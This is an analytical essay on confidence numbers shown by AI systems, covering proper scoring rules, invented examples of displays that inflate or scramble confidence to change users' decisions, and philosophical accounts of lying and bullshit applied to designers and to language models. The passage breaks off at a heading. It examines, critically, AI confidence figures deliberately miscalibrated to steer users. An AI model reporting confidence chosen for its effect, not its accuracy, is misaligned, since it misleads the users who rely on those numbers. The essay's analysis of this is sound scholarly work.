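To judge whether a person is guided by the truth, we have to guess what her reasons for speaking would have been if she had believed something else. With an AI system, we can check something more definite, the objective, which is the formula its designers maximize or minimize to choose the confidence number. In the sense used here, a system "cares" about accuracy if the objective gives a worse score when the number becomes less accurate and everything else stays the same.

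### Scoring the number

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, he was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". His penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened. Let r be the number a system reports, and let y be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is (r − y)². If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected penalty is

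p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right depends only on p, so r does not affect it. The first term is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. A system that is right 60% of the time therefore has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it reports 60% and 0.28 if it reports 80%.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the probability the forecaster believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Some natural penalties are not even proper. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. Under that penalty, a system that is right 60% of the time can lower its expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.40 by reporting 100% instead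 of 60%.

A strictly proper score rewards forecasts for being informative as well as calibrated. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated but gets an average Brier penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who can tell likely wet days from likely dry ones, and reports accurate probabilities for both, gets a lower penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel show that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the probability of the outcome given all the available information.

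### Scoring the decision

An objective that counts only people's decisions works differently, as an invented example shows. A user answers multiple-choice questions of four equally common kinds. On her own, she is right 60% of the time on every kind, while an AI is right 55%, 65%, 75% and 90% of the time on the four kinds. The AI suggests an answer to each question and displays a confidence number. She accepts the suggestion if the number is 80% or more, and otherwise keeps her own answer. The designer wants as many of her final answers as possible to be correct.

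If the display shows the calibrated numbers, she accepts only the suggestions marked 90%. Her accuracy is then (60 + 60 + 60 + 90) / 4 = 67.5%. She would do better to accept the 65% and 75% suggestions too, since both beat her own 60%. A designer can get her to do so by showing a number of at least 80% in those cases. Displays A and B both do this:

| Display | Numbers shown for the four kinds | Final answers correct | Expected Brier penalty |
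|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 55%, 65%, 75%, 90% | 67.5% | 0.188 |
| A | 55%, 80%, 80%, 90% | 72.5% | 0.194 |
| B | 10%, 99%, 80%, 85% | 72.5% | 0.269 |

Display A raises two numbers just far enough to change the user's decisions. Display B scrambles the order of the confidence numbers, giving its highest number to answers that are right 65% of the time and showing 10% for answers that are right more than half the time. Its Brier penalty is higher than that of a display that always reads 50%. But the user makes the same decisions with both displays, so an objective that counts only correct final answers scores them equally. Both reach 72.5%, the most she can achieve by choosing between her own answer and the AI's, so under that objective a designer who found B first would have no reason to look further.

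Even a tiny extra reward for accuracy would break this tie in favor of A, which has the lowest Brier penalty of all the displays that lead to the best decisions. A limit on the expected calibration error, like the one in the model by Feng and Tang, could also separate the two, because the error is 0.05 for A and about 0.22 for B. Requiring perfect calibration would rule out both, but the designer still wouldn't have to show the original four numbers. She could show 82.5% for both the 75% and the 90% cases, which is calibrated because the two kinds are equally common and 82.5% is their average. The user would accept both kinds and be right 71.25% of the time overall. The designer can therefore get most of the improvement in this example without any miscalibration, if she is willing to hide which of the two kinds of answer is more reliable.

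### Right answers and right numbers

The outcome objective depends on whether the AI's answers are correct. Suppose the AI's accuracy on the third kind of question fell from 75% to 50%. With display A, the user would keep accepting those answers, and her overall accuracy would drop to 66.25%. A designer who repeated the optimization would lower the third number below 80%, so that the user kept her own answers on those questions, and her accuracy would recover to 68.75%. But whether the number itself is accurate affects the objective only where changing the number changes what the user does.

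The Stanford method has the same structure, because its formula for altering the display is fitted to a penalty on the person's final response. A designer may also need accurate probabilities to display inaccurate ones. In the theoretical part of their paper, Vodrahalli and colleagues assume that the AI's original numbers are calibrated. Without that assumption, they explain, the best display can't be calculated, because nobody would know how often the advice was right. If the original numbers are miscalibrated, the designer has to correct them before distorting them, or work from a record of which answers turned out to be correct, as the Stanford group did when fitting its formula.

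The optimizer needs more or less of the truth depending on the decision. In the invented example, the designer only has to know whether the AI's accuracy on each kind of question is above or below the user's 60%. The same displays would still be best if the AI were right 85% of the time on the second kind instead of 65%. This concern for truth is instrumental, since the truth matters only because it serves another goal. Philosophers' definitions of bullshit differ on whether instrumental concern is enough to avoid bullshit.

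Accuracy is also different from information. Display A shows 80% for two kinds of answer, so a user could never tell them apart by the number, however much feedback she got. Display B shows a different number for each kind. With enough feedback, she could learn that a displayed 99% means an actual probability of 65% and that 85% means 90%, and recover all four probabilities. B is much less accurate than A, but it gives more information to a user who has learned what its numbers mean. This difference doesn't affect the objective either, as long as the user keeps her rule of accepting at 80%.

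### When the calibrated number is among the best

The calibrated display did badly because the user required too high a confidence number before accepting a suggestion. If she accepted any suggestion shown at 60% or more, she would accept the last three kinds with the calibrated display and reach 72.5%. But she would get the same result with A, B, or any display that put the first number below 60% and the others at or above it. The calibrated display would therefore be only one of several equally good choices.

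Levinstein shows that different forecasts can be equally useful to someone who faces one known decision and acts sensibly on a probability. In his example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Given how much she dislikes getting wet and carrying an umbrella for nothing, she should take it if the chance of rain is above 40%. Forecasts of 41% and 99% are equally useful to her because they lead to the same action. If she scores forecasts by the losses they cause her, an honest forecast is never worse on average than another, but many others are just as good. Levinstein calls such a score "merely proper".

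Machine learning researchers often use measures that don't depend on the exact probability a system gives, even when they aren't trying to influence anybody. For instance, the share of correct classifications usually depends only on whether each probability is above or below 50%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers used the share of correct classifications, while the Brier score and similar rules were rare at all three.

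### Varied users and graded responses

The answer changes if the designer doesn't know what decisions people will base on the number. For any two different probabilities, a person whose threshold for acting falls between them would act on one but not the other. The statistician Mark Schervish made this precise in a theorem published in 1989. Suppose people act sensibly on a forecast and we score it by their average losses over many possible thresholds. The score is strictly proper if every range of thresholds, however narrow, carries some weight. Levinstein uses the theorem to argue that someone who values beliefs only for their practical use still has a reason to want accurate ones, because she seldom knows in advance which decisions she will face.

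The invented example can be extended to show how this works. Instead of one user, imagine a large population whose accuracy without help is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each person accepts the AI's answer if the displayed number is higher than her own accuracy. When the display shows r for an answer that is right with probability p, a fraction r of the population accepts it. The rest rely on themselves, so the share of correct final answers is

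rp + (1 − r²) / 2

The expected share of correct final answers is largest when the displayed confidence, r, equals the probability that the answer is right, p. Any other number lowers that share by (r − p)² / 2, half the extra Brier penalty for the same error. Showing 80% for answers that are right 65% of the time lowers accuracy on those questions by 1.1 percentage points, and showing 99% lowers it by 5.8 points. The objective counts only correct final answers, yet maximizing it produces the same numbers as minimizing the Brier penalty.

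Other mixtures of decisions lead to other strictly proper scores. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome, puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains. Levinstein points out that extreme thresholds matter for house insurance, where a 1% chance of fire and a 0.01% chance justify very different premiums. But he doubts that anyone would act differently on one chance in a million and one in ten million. So for real decisions, the incentive to be accurate is stronger in some parts of the scale than in others.

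The incentive to be accurate can also disappear across a range of forecasts. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) studies searches in which someone has to decide where to look first, and finds that the score is typically flat over such ranges when there are only a limited number of possible search costs. Flores and colleagues deliberately restrict the thresholds in their version of the Brier score. For example, doctors deciding on a biopsy might consider thresholds between 5% and 20%, and a score that covers only this range treats forecasts of 40% and 90% alike.

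All these results assume that people use the number sensibly. Suppose instead that everyone accepts the AI's answer only if the number exceeds their own accuracy by 20 points. The best number to display for an answer that is right 65% of the time is then 85%. Because users differ in accuracy, there is still only one best number, but for answers that are right up to 80% of the time, it is always 20 points too high. Optimizing for outcomes can therefore make the displayed number closely track the true probability without making it accurate.

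A single user can have a similar effect if her response is a matter of degree. In the Stanford experiments, people moved a pointer along a scale, and the penalty depended on where it ended up. Vodrahalli and colleagues consider a simplified person who either ignores the advice or adopts the displayed confidence as her own. If she adopts it, her penalty is the logarithmic score of the displayed number. Suppose she adopts only numbers of at least 80%, and the AI is right 75% of the time. Her expected penalty is 0.57 if the display shows 80% and 1.16 if it shows 99%, so the designer does best to exaggerate just enough that she adopts the number. Real participants often left their response unchanged, and sometimes moved only part of the way toward the advice, so the objective in the actual experiment gave less reason for restraint.

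The Stanford group also limited the possible displays in advance. Its formula never gives a less reliable answer a higher number than a more reliable one, which rules out anything like display B. The objective alone would not have guaranteed this ordering. Vodrahalli and colleagues chose the formula because it was easy to optimize, simple to understand and flexible enough for their data.

This restriction still leaves a lot of freedom. For the four kinds of question in the invented example, the formula can produce confidence numbers of roughly 73%, 80%, 87% and 95%, or roughly 79%, 85%, 90% and 96%. Both sets give a user who accepts answers shown at 80% or above her best possible accuracy. She can trust either set to rank the answers correctly, but not as a measure of how often they are right.

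### Users who know something the AI does not

So far, accuracy has meant matching how often the AI is right among cases that look alike to it. A user with information of her own may need a more specific kind of accuracy, because calibrated numbers can still rank cases in the wrong order given what she knows. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that such reversals can prevent a user from making the best decisions if she sensibly treats higher confidence, the AI's or her own, as a reason for more belief.

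Their proof includes a small construction with three levels of confidence for the person and three for the AI. The table below applies it, with illustrative figures, to a doctor and a program assessing 600 patients. Each filled cell represents 100 patients and shows the share who are ill.

| Doctor's own confidence that the patient is ill | Program shows 40% | Program shows 50% | Program shows 80% |
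|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The program is perfectly calibrated, since the average of each column matches the number it shows. The doctor's judgment is also informative: 20% of the patients are ill when her confidence that they are ill is low, 50% when it is medium and 60% when it is high. Suppose she should treat a patient whenever illness is more likely than not. The best rule is to treat the three groups in which 80% are ill, which gives the right decision for 480 of the 600 patients. But when the program shows 50%, she then has to treat the patients she is moderately sure are ill and leave the ones she is very sure are ill, which no sensible doctor would do. If more confidence can never count against treatment, the best rule gets only 420 decisions right.

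The table is contrived, but Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can arise even if the program reports the exact probability of illness given everything it can observe. That probability is an average over patients whom the doctor can distinguish but the program can't. The program's 50% is the correct average for all the patients in its column, even though neither group within the column has a 50% chance of illness. Nalisnick and colleagues connect this to the reference class problem in philosophy and statistics, the question of which group of similar cases should determine a probability.

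In their card game, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tried calibrating the numbers separately for each level of the user's confidence, which would also solve the doctor's problem. The program would first ask the doctor how sure she was. If she was very sure, it would show 20% for the patients it had previously put at 50%, and if she was moderately sure, it would show 80%. These numbers would be more accurate and would also lead to better decisions. But a designer who cared only about the treatment decision could show 49% and 51% instead, and a doctor who treated every patient above 50% would treat the same patients.

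Perfect separate calibration isn't necessary, because smaller reversals do less damage. If a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and no reversal is larger than α, some sensible rule comes within 2.5α of the best possible average. In a later paper, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, they and a co-author show that if there are no reversals, the user needs only one cutoff for the AI's number at each level of her own confidence. With three levels of confidence and a hundred possible numbers, she has to learn three cutoffs instead of 300 separate decisions.

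In the 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also looked for reversals in data that Vodrahalli and others had collected on the art, city, sarcasm and income tasks. Among 471 American participants, confidence rose with the AI's number whether they started out sure or unsure, which fits the assumption about sensible users. The city task had only one reversal, and the others had more. Advice improved people's judgments on all four tasks, but they did better than the AI's number alone only on the city task. Four tasks that differ in many other ways are thin evidence, and the researchers urged caution about their conclusions until someone had varied alignment within a single task, as they later did in their card game.

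They offer their theory as a way to understand the Stanford group's puzzling finding that uncalibrated numbers can help. It explains why calibrated numbers may disappoint, but not why exaggerating them improved decisions. The Stanford formula treats every user alike and keeps the AI's numbers in their original order. If a doctor is more confident about one group of patients than another, and a program also gives that group higher numbers, both will still be true after the formula raises the program's numbers, and any reversal between the two groups will remain. The gains are easier to explain if participants had been taking too little advice from a source that was more accurate than they were.

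## Is such a number bullshit, a lie, or both?

A designer who shows users an outcome-optimized number may be lying, bullshitting, doing both or doing neither, depending on what the designer believed and what they would have shown if they had believed something else. Four invented designers cover the main possibilities. Each shows users a percentage labeled "AI confidence" with no further explanation.

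- The inflater has a calibrated number for every answer and raises it by a fixed rule. She wants users to think the system more reliable than it is, so that they accept more of its suggestions.
- The tailor also has the calibrated number. She uses a model of each user to predict what that person will do after seeing any given percentage, and displays one that leads to the best decision.
- The optimizer trains the display directly on how well people and the system do together. She never computes a calibrated number.
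- The pragmatist tried out several displays, one of them calibrated. She shows the calibrated one only because it produced the best decisions.

Suppose that by displaying 80%, the designer tells users the answer has an 80% chance of being correct. If answers of that kind are right only 60% of the time, the statement is false, and a designer who has the calibrated number knows this. The optimizer then seems to be the clearest case of bullshit without a lie, because she has no belief to contradict. The inflater and the tailor might be both lying and bullshitting.

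The Stanford display resembles the work of more than one designer. Vodrahalli and colleagues started from roughly calibrated numbers and applied one formula to everybody, like the inflater, but they fitted the formula to people's final answers, as the optimizer would. They also described the tailor's method as a possibility, writing that a designer with perfect knowledge of how someone uses advice could correct for that person's biases by sometimes overstating and sometimes understating the AI's confidence.

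Kotzee (2019), in *Bullshit Assertion*, defends Frankfurt by sorting speakers according to their beliefs. An honest speaker believes what she asserts and wants the hearer to believe it too. A liar asserts the opposite of what she believes and wants the hearer to believe what she says. A bullshitter has no belief either way and speaks for some other purpose, such as impressing the hearer.

| Account | Inflater | Tailor | Optimizer | Pragmatist |
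|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie: asserting what one believes is false | Yes | Yes, unless the two numbers coincide | No | No |
| Lie: also intending to deceive | Yes | Only if she wants the number believed | No | No |
| Bullshit: Frankfurt | No | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| Bullshit: Stokke and Fallis, 2017 definition | No | Not if she wants the number believed | Yes | Arguably |
| Bullshit: Stokke and Fallis, 2025 test | Not for exact percentages | Yes | Yes | Depends on why accuracy worked |
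| Bullshit: Easwaran | No | Not if she wants the number believed | Yes | No |
| Bullshit: Kotzee | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bullshit: Johnson | No | No, where she is lying | Yes | No |
| Bullshit: Cova, judging only the number | If a simple check exposes it | If a simple check exposes it | If a simple check exposes it | No |

### Designers who know the calibrated number

Suppose the inflater's rule adds 1 to the log-odds, so that an answer with a 60% chance of being right is shown as about 80%. She believes the displayed number is false and wants users to believe it, so she is lying on either definition. She is lying even though she never looks at the individual numbers, because she knows her rule raises all of them.

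A designer with a better motive could use a similar rule. If she knows that users will treat 80% as if it meant 60%, she may report 80% when she believes the probability is 60%, just so that they get the right impression. She is still asserting something she believes is false, but she doesn't intend to deceive anyone about the probability, so she is lying only under the simpler definition.

It is harder to show that the inflater is bullshitting. She shows 60% as 80%, 70% as 86% and 80% as 92%, so her display follows the truth closely. Frankfurt says an effective liar has to "design his falsehood under the guidance of that truth", and she does. She also passes the 2025 test, which a speaker fails if she would make the same statement for the same reasons whether or not she believed it. The inflater shows 80% only when she believes the chance is 60%. If she believed it was 80%, she would show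 92%.

This verdict changes if the display is coarser. Suppose a green badge meaning "at least 80% likely to be correct" replaces the percentage. Under the same rule, every answer with at least a 60% chance of being correct gets the badge. The inflater shows it to get suggestions accepted, both for answers at 85%, where she believes the badge's message, and for answers at 65%, where she doesn't. At 65% she is lying and, by the 2025 test, also bullshitting, although her rule and motive haven't changed.

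The tailor is a better candidate for both charges. Take the user from the earlier example, who is right 60% of the time on her own and accepts a suggestion only if the display shows 80% or more. When an answer has a 65% chance of being right, the tailor shows 80%, because the user will do better by accepting it. The tailor would show 80% for the same reason if the chance were 75%, or if it were 80% and the number were therefore true. Another user, no more accurate, accepts anything shown at 60% or more, so the tailor can show him the true figure of 65% for the same answer. The tailor has then lied to the first user and told the second the truth, but chose neither number because it was true or because it was false.

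Louise, the umbrella seller, could perhaps say that if the rain had been real, she would have mentioned it because it was true. The tailor can't say this about the number she displays, because anyone who inspects the procedure for picking it can see that it never checks whether the displayed number matches the calibrated one. She resembles the advertisers whom Frankfurt came to regard as both bullshitters and liars.

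Under other accounts, the answer depends on whether whoever tailors the number needs users to believe it. Under Stokke and Fallis's 2017 definition, a liar who wants people to accept one particular false answer is not bullshitting.

The inflater is clearly a liar of this kind. The tailor is one only if she wants the user to believe "80%". But her model predicts actions, so if showing 99% or making the screen flash would produce the same action, she has no reason to prefer 80%. In that case she is more like the orator who will say anything to look patriotic. Under Easwaran's definitions, too, a tailor is lying if she relies on users' trust in her honesty and bullshitting if she only wants a reaction.

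Kotzee's scheme doesn't cover someone who tailors a number only to get a reaction. She isn't a bullshitter, because she believes the number is false, and she isn't a liar, because she isn't trying to get the user to believe it. Yet one of Kotzee's own examples includes someone like her. A man talking with soldiers says that it took a Mussolini to make the trains run on time. He knows this is untrue and doesn't especially want them to believe it, but he wants to sound tough. Kotzee presents this as both lying and bullshitting. If Kotzee is right, someone can bullshit even while believing that what they say is false.

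### The designer who never finds out

The optimizer has no opinion on whether an answer is 60% or 80% likely to be correct, so she can't believe that the displayed number is false, and on the usual definitions she can't be lying. She is a bullshitter on nearly every account. She fits Kotzee's description exactly. On Easwaran's account, she is bullshitting whether or not she wants users to believe the number, because she neither believes nor disbelieves it. She also meets definitions based on carelessness, since calibrating a model is fairly routine and she didn't bother to do it.

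The optimizer's closest human counterpart is Edwina, the advertiser who never asked whether the weight-loss pill worked. Reitsma stresses that Edwina's indifference is "local". She can fool the public only because she has worked hard to learn what it will believe, and she may care deeply about the facts of baseball or the law. The optimizer is just as rigorous about how people respond and which of their final answers are right, and is indifferent only to whether the percentage on the screen is accurate.

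Stokke and Fallis note, however, that a few philosophers, including Carson, think a speaker lies if she merely fails to believe what she asserts. By that standard, the optimizer is lying, and the pragmatist is the only one of the four who certainly isn't.

Her ignorance may also be temporary. She needs a record of the correct answers to train the display, so she can easily compare the average displayed number with the share of answers that were right. Suppose the average number is 92% but only 80% of the answers were right. She still can't tell which individual numbers are too high, but she now believes they are too high overall. If she leaves the display as it is, her position is close to the inflater's.

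Or she may sincerely assume that a display trained to produce good decisions must be accurate. Kotzee would treat this as an honest mistake rather than bullshit. His example is a man who has read a little about cold fusion online and earnestly declares that one particular device is our best hope for it.

*The Wrong of Bullshit* (2023) argues that bullshit can be unintentional and that what makes it wrong is negligence, a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take to avoid harming others. A roofer who throws debris into a busy street without looking is negligent whether she is lazy, ignorant or malicious. By this standard, a designer who sincerely believes in an unchecked number can still be at fault.

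Cova's account of bullshit as a product doesn't depend on what any designer believed. A false confidence number of 80% is bullshit in his sense if it looks informative but a layperson could easily find out that it isn't, for instance from a published record showing that answers marked 80% are right 60% of the time. If nobody publishes such a record, the same number seems not to count as bullshit. This makes the account awkward for judging confidence displays, because a company could avoid the label by keeping its results private.

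Under Cova's separate definition of bullshitting as an activity, a person bullshits if she cares more about the general impression she makes than about the particular claims she gets people to accept, and knows she has no good reason to think that the impression is warranted. The optimizer meets the first condition but may not meet the second. If the general impression is "you can rely on this answer", and her data show that people do better when they rely on it, the impression is warranted even though the percentage is not.

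### Caring about the truth for another reason

The pragmatist believes her number, and it is accurate, so she isn't lying. But she may still be bullshitting, because accuracy mattered to her choice only through its results. Kenyon and Saul, in *Bald-Faced Bullshit and Authoritarian Political Speech*, discuss Boris Johnson, who seems to have chosen his words this way. Before the 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union, he wrote one newspaper column in favor of leaving and another against, and decided at the last minute which to publish. They say it is generally accepted that he picked the one he thought would serve his career. Even if the published column had been right on every point, it would still be natural to say that he was bullshitting. The pragmatist also had rival versions ready and chose between them by their results.

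Cova gives two examples that suggest this verdict is too harsh. A student gives correct answers in an exam but cares more about her grade than about the truth. A scientist seeks the truth in order to win a Nobel Prize, and revises his theories whenever the evidence goes against them. Cova thinks it would be very strange to call either of them a bullshitter. If he is right, someone can care about the truth purely as a means to something else without bullshitting, so the pragmatist may not be bullshitting either.

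If speakers had to care about truth for its own sake to avoid bullshitting, most lies would be bullshit, as Cova warns. Kenyon and Saul make a similar point about a criminal who lies on the witness stand and fundamentally cares about staying out of jail, not about the truth. The same requirement would make bullshitters of all four display designers, and also of a designer who calibrates her numbers meticulously because a regulator will fine her if she doesn't.

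Some philosophers accept that ordinary liars are bullshitters. Stokke and Fallis describe this position, which Fallis once defended, and explain how it would deal with Jerry and his invented dinner. On this view, we hesitate to class Jerry with Louise only because he is sparing a friend's feelings while she is making money, and that moral difference distorts our judgment about what each is doing with words. The explanation may be right, but if bullshit covers Jerry, the witness and the meticulous calibrator, we learn nothing specific about an outcome-optimized number by calling it bullshit.

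The 2025 test is a middle way because it requires only that a speaker's reasons be sensitive to what she believes. The scientist meets this requirement because he would not present a theory he had come to believe was false, and the student who wants a good grade meets it for the same reason.

But the test counts two of Cova's other students as bullshitters, and Cova finds it odd to call them that. One is a creationist who gives the biology teacher the expected answers without believing them. The other knows that experts dispute his teacher's reading of a great philosopher, doesn't care who is right, and writes what the teacher wants to hear. Each would write the same thing for the same reason whatever he believed. A defender of the test could reply that exam answers only show what a student has learned and don't really assert anything. But that reply would also excuse a standard example of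 a bullshitter, the student who can't answer the question and fills the page with true remarks about something else.

Whether a designer of confidence numbers passes the test depends heavily on who her users are. Suppose she has the calibrated numbers and wants only to maximize the share of correct final answers. If her one user accepts suggestions at 80% or more, she will show 80% for answers she believes are 65%, 75% or 80% likely to be right, so she fails the test. If her users are instead the large population from the previous section, whose members accept a suggestion when the displayed number is higher than their own accuracy, the best number to show them is the accurate one. She then displays 80% only when she believes 80%, and she passes because, like the prize-seeking scientist, she gets what she wants only if what she says is true.

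Finally, suppose these users all demand a margin of 20 points before they accept advice. She now does best by showing 80% for an answer at 60%, and 100% for an answer at 80%. She shows 80% only when she believes that number is false, so she passes the test as an ordinary liar does. The same objective has made her a bullshitter, an honest reporter or a liar, depending on her audience.

The pragmatist's case therefore depends on why the calibrated display worked best. If any inaccurate display would have misled some of her users, she would have rejected inaccurate numbers. But if she had only one user, and a scrambled display would have worked equally well for that user, she chose the accurate display by luck. She would then have shown the same numbers whether they were true or false, and Stokke and Fallis would call her statements "only accidentally truthful".

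The honest reporter's accurate numbers aren't bullshit just because she would start exaggerating if her users began to demand a margin. Her willingness to exaggerate is a good reason not to trust her in general, but it doesn't change what she is doing when she reports accurately. Similarly, Jerry would not be bullshitting on an evening when he really was having dinner with his mother.

A teacher marks the exam student's answer and a prize committee assesses the scientist's theory, so both are judged on the truth of what they say. For the designer with one user, an outcome objective scores the user's decision instead. She may care intensely about which answers are right, which is a real concern for truth, without caring whether what she tells the user is true. Frankfurt's bullshitter also pays attention to any facts that affect whether he will get away with what he says. An instrumental concern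 for truth seems to rule out bullshit only when it gives the speaker a reason to get the statement itself right.

### If the purpose is stated

Frankfurt also requires a bullshitter to hide his indifference to truth. According to *The Wrong of Bullshit*, Frankfurt later added that the bullshitter hides it to manipulate people. Hearers must also have reason to think that the speaker is asserting truths, so Stephen King is not bullshitting when he writes novels.

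A percentage beside the words "AI confidence" looks like a measurement, and users can reasonably take it for the system's own estimate of its accuracy. If the designer picked it for its effect on them, the label hides what she is doing in much the way Frankfurt describes. But he requires an attempt to deceive, and some designers only fail to mention what they are doing. An optimizer who took the label from a standard template without thinking about it isn't trying to hide anything. The pragmatist has little to hide, since users would read her numbers in much the same way if they knew why she chose them.

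Now suppose a notice next to the number reads, "We set this percentage to help you decide well. It may differ from the chance that the answer is correct." On Frankfurt's account, the number is then no longer bullshit, just as friends' talk in a bull session isn't. Reitsma gives the example of poker, where players may bluff because everyone at the table knows that truthfulness isn't expected during the game. The number is no longer a lie either, because it is no longer presented as the chance that the answer is correct.

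The number is then only a recommendation written as a percentage. The tailor's 80% is a sincere recommendation, because she shows it only where accepting the answer will help. The loan firm that reports 70% for every applicant could not honestly post the same notice, since it chose the figure to earn fees. Whether a designer's good intentions justify a misleading number shown without a notice is a separate question.

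The notice protects some users more than others. If the inflater also publishes her rule, users can work backward from the displayed 80% to 60%, just as a family can read a kitchen clock they know is five minutes fast. The tailor's users can't do this without her model of them, and the optimizer's users can't do it at all, because the optimizer has no accurate number to recover.

Kenyon and Saul define bullshit by a lack of concern for the audience as truth seekers, so a speaker who is open about it can still be bullshitting. One case of bullshit they call exceptionally clear is Donald Trump's claim to the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, that the United States had a trade deficit with Canada. Trump later told a different audience that he had had no idea whether this was true. The case is weaker evidence that a speaker can bullshit despite giving advance notice, because Trump gave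 Trudeau no warning when he made the claim.

The example shows that an admission has to reach the people who see the numbers. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that the altered numbers can mislead, but they don't report warning participants about the change. A disclosure in a research paper or technical manual doesn't inform someone who sees only the screen.

Even a clear notice on the screen may not satisfy Kenyon and Saul. A user who wants to know how likely the answer is to be right learns from the notice only that the percentage doesn't measure this. The designer could show concern for her as a truth seeker by offering the calibrated number on request. The tailor could offer it immediately, but the optimizer would have to compute it first. Under the 2025 test, neither is guided by the truth in choosing the main display even with the notice, but saying so then describes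 their method more than it accuses them.

A vague notice, such as "confidence values are indicative only", could leave users worse off than a clear one. Zubia Landa argues that bullshitters enjoy a tolerance that liars don't, which lets them evade responsibility for what they say, and that the way they construct a statement can help produce this tolerance. With a vague notice, an exact-looking 80% would still influence users, and the designer could answer any complaint by saying she had never promised it was accurate.

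## What do analyses of language models as bullshitters add?

The inflater, the tailor, the optimizer and the pragmatist all decide what a display will show, but nobody decides in advance what a chatbot will write. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and that write by picking one likely word after another. Philosophers have argued since 2023 about whether the resulting text is bullshit. The dispute matters for confidence numbers because it has led researchers to try to measure indifference to truth, and because language models now produce confidence numbers of their own.

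### Soft and hard bullshit

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit, even when it is correct. They object to calling its errors "hallucinations", because someone who hallucinates misperceives the world and a language model perceives nothing. The word also suggests that something unusual happens when the output is false, whereas the program writes true and false sentences in the same way. They don't think the errors are lies either, since lying takes some concern for what is true.

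They distinguish soft bullshit, which is speech or text that is merely indifferent to truth, from hard bullshit, which also misleads the audience about what the speaker is up to. Frankfurt's explicit account requires this deception, but some of his own examples seem to be soft. Fania Pascal was surely not hiding anything from Wittgenstein when she compared herself to a run-over dog, and advertisers who associate cigarettes with brave cowboys hardly expect viewers to think the advertisers believe in the association.

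Hicks and his co-authors are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit. They reason that if it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths, and if it does have intentions, those must reflect its design, which is meant to produce text that reads as though a person wrote it. True sentences often help with that, so ChatGPT will be right more often than chance, but so will many human bullshitters.

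Hicks and colleagues are more tentative about hard bullshit, which requires something like an aim to mislead. ChatGPT might have such an aim because developers refined it through a process resembling artificial selection, and some philosophers think that selection for a function can give a thing goals. On this account, ChatGPT's function is to pass for a normal conversation partner, which gives people a false idea of what they are dealing with. Hicks and colleagues acknowledge that this argument depends on controversial views about minds. They also offer a more modest description, in which ChatGPT is a "bullshit machine" and the bullshitter is the person who uses it to write an essay without caring whether the essay is true.

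The case for soft bullshit is weaker where it relies on the absence of intentions, because a rock doesn't intend to convey truths either. "ChatGPT is bullshit" replies that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like statements. But a digital thermometer also has no intentions and produces something that looks like a statement, and nobody would call an accurate thermometer a bullshitter, presumably because its makers designed it to show the right temperature. The argument therefore has to rest on what a system was designed to do. By that standard, a confidence display is like the thermometer if it was designed to be calibrated, but not if it was optimized for outcomes.

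### Can a system without aims be indifferent?

Pritchard (2026) denies in *AI and Bullshit* that chatbots are bullshitters of any kind. He thinks indifference to the truth depends on motives. A bullshitter wants to impress people, win an argument or get a job, and ranks the truth below these aims. A chatbot has no motives, so it has nothing to rank and "doesn't even rise to the level of indifference".

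Pritchard still thinks chatbots share the bullshitter's main defect as a source of information. He argues that a good record is not enough reason to rely on something. A parachute with one weak part may open 99 times out of 100, but nobody should rely on it, because it could easily fail. A bullshitter who happens to tell the truth could easily have said something false, because nothing in how he chooses his words prevents it. Pritchard thinks the same is true of a chatbot whose answers are mostly right, because it learned from what people have written about the world and has no contact with the world itself. The premise that a chatbot has no such contact fits a model that answers from memory better than one that looks things up or runs calculations.

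His point about reliance also applies to confidence displays, and it needs no theory of machine minds. In the earlier example, display A, which raised two numbers, and display B, which scrambled the order, led the user to the same decisions. A designer who found A could easily have found B instead, so users shouldn't rely on A's percentages, even where they are accurate. But the test has to apply to the number rather than the answer beside it, because a display is working as it should when three in ten of the answers it shows at 70% are wrong.

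One reply to Pritchard is to look for the motives in the people who built the system. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu did this in 2023 when they defined a language model's bullshit by its designers' intent. This approach fits a confidence display better than a chatbot, because somebody chose the rule that produces every number in the display. A chatbot's developers may sincerely want accurate answers and still train it in a way that doesn't produce them.

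Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reply differently in *Machine Bullshit*. They treat the outcomes a system favors as its "effective intent" and the way it represents the facts internally as its "effective belief". Researchers can then test for indifference without deciding whether the system has a mind. But these definitions also attribute intentions to very simple systems. The Stanford formula has only two adjustable parameters, yet its effective intent would be to improve people's final answers, and its effective belief would be the calibrated probability it starts from. That does little harm if people use the terms only to describe what the formula does, not to blame it.

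Routledge (2025) rejects the Glasgow argument in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, arguing that it has implausible implications and drawing on rival philosophical accounts of what gives an artifact its function. Those accounts matter most for the claim about hard bullshit, which assumes that ChatGPT's function is to pass for a person. He also presents evidence that talk of bullshit makes it harder to teach students to use these tools more safely.

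### Training on approval

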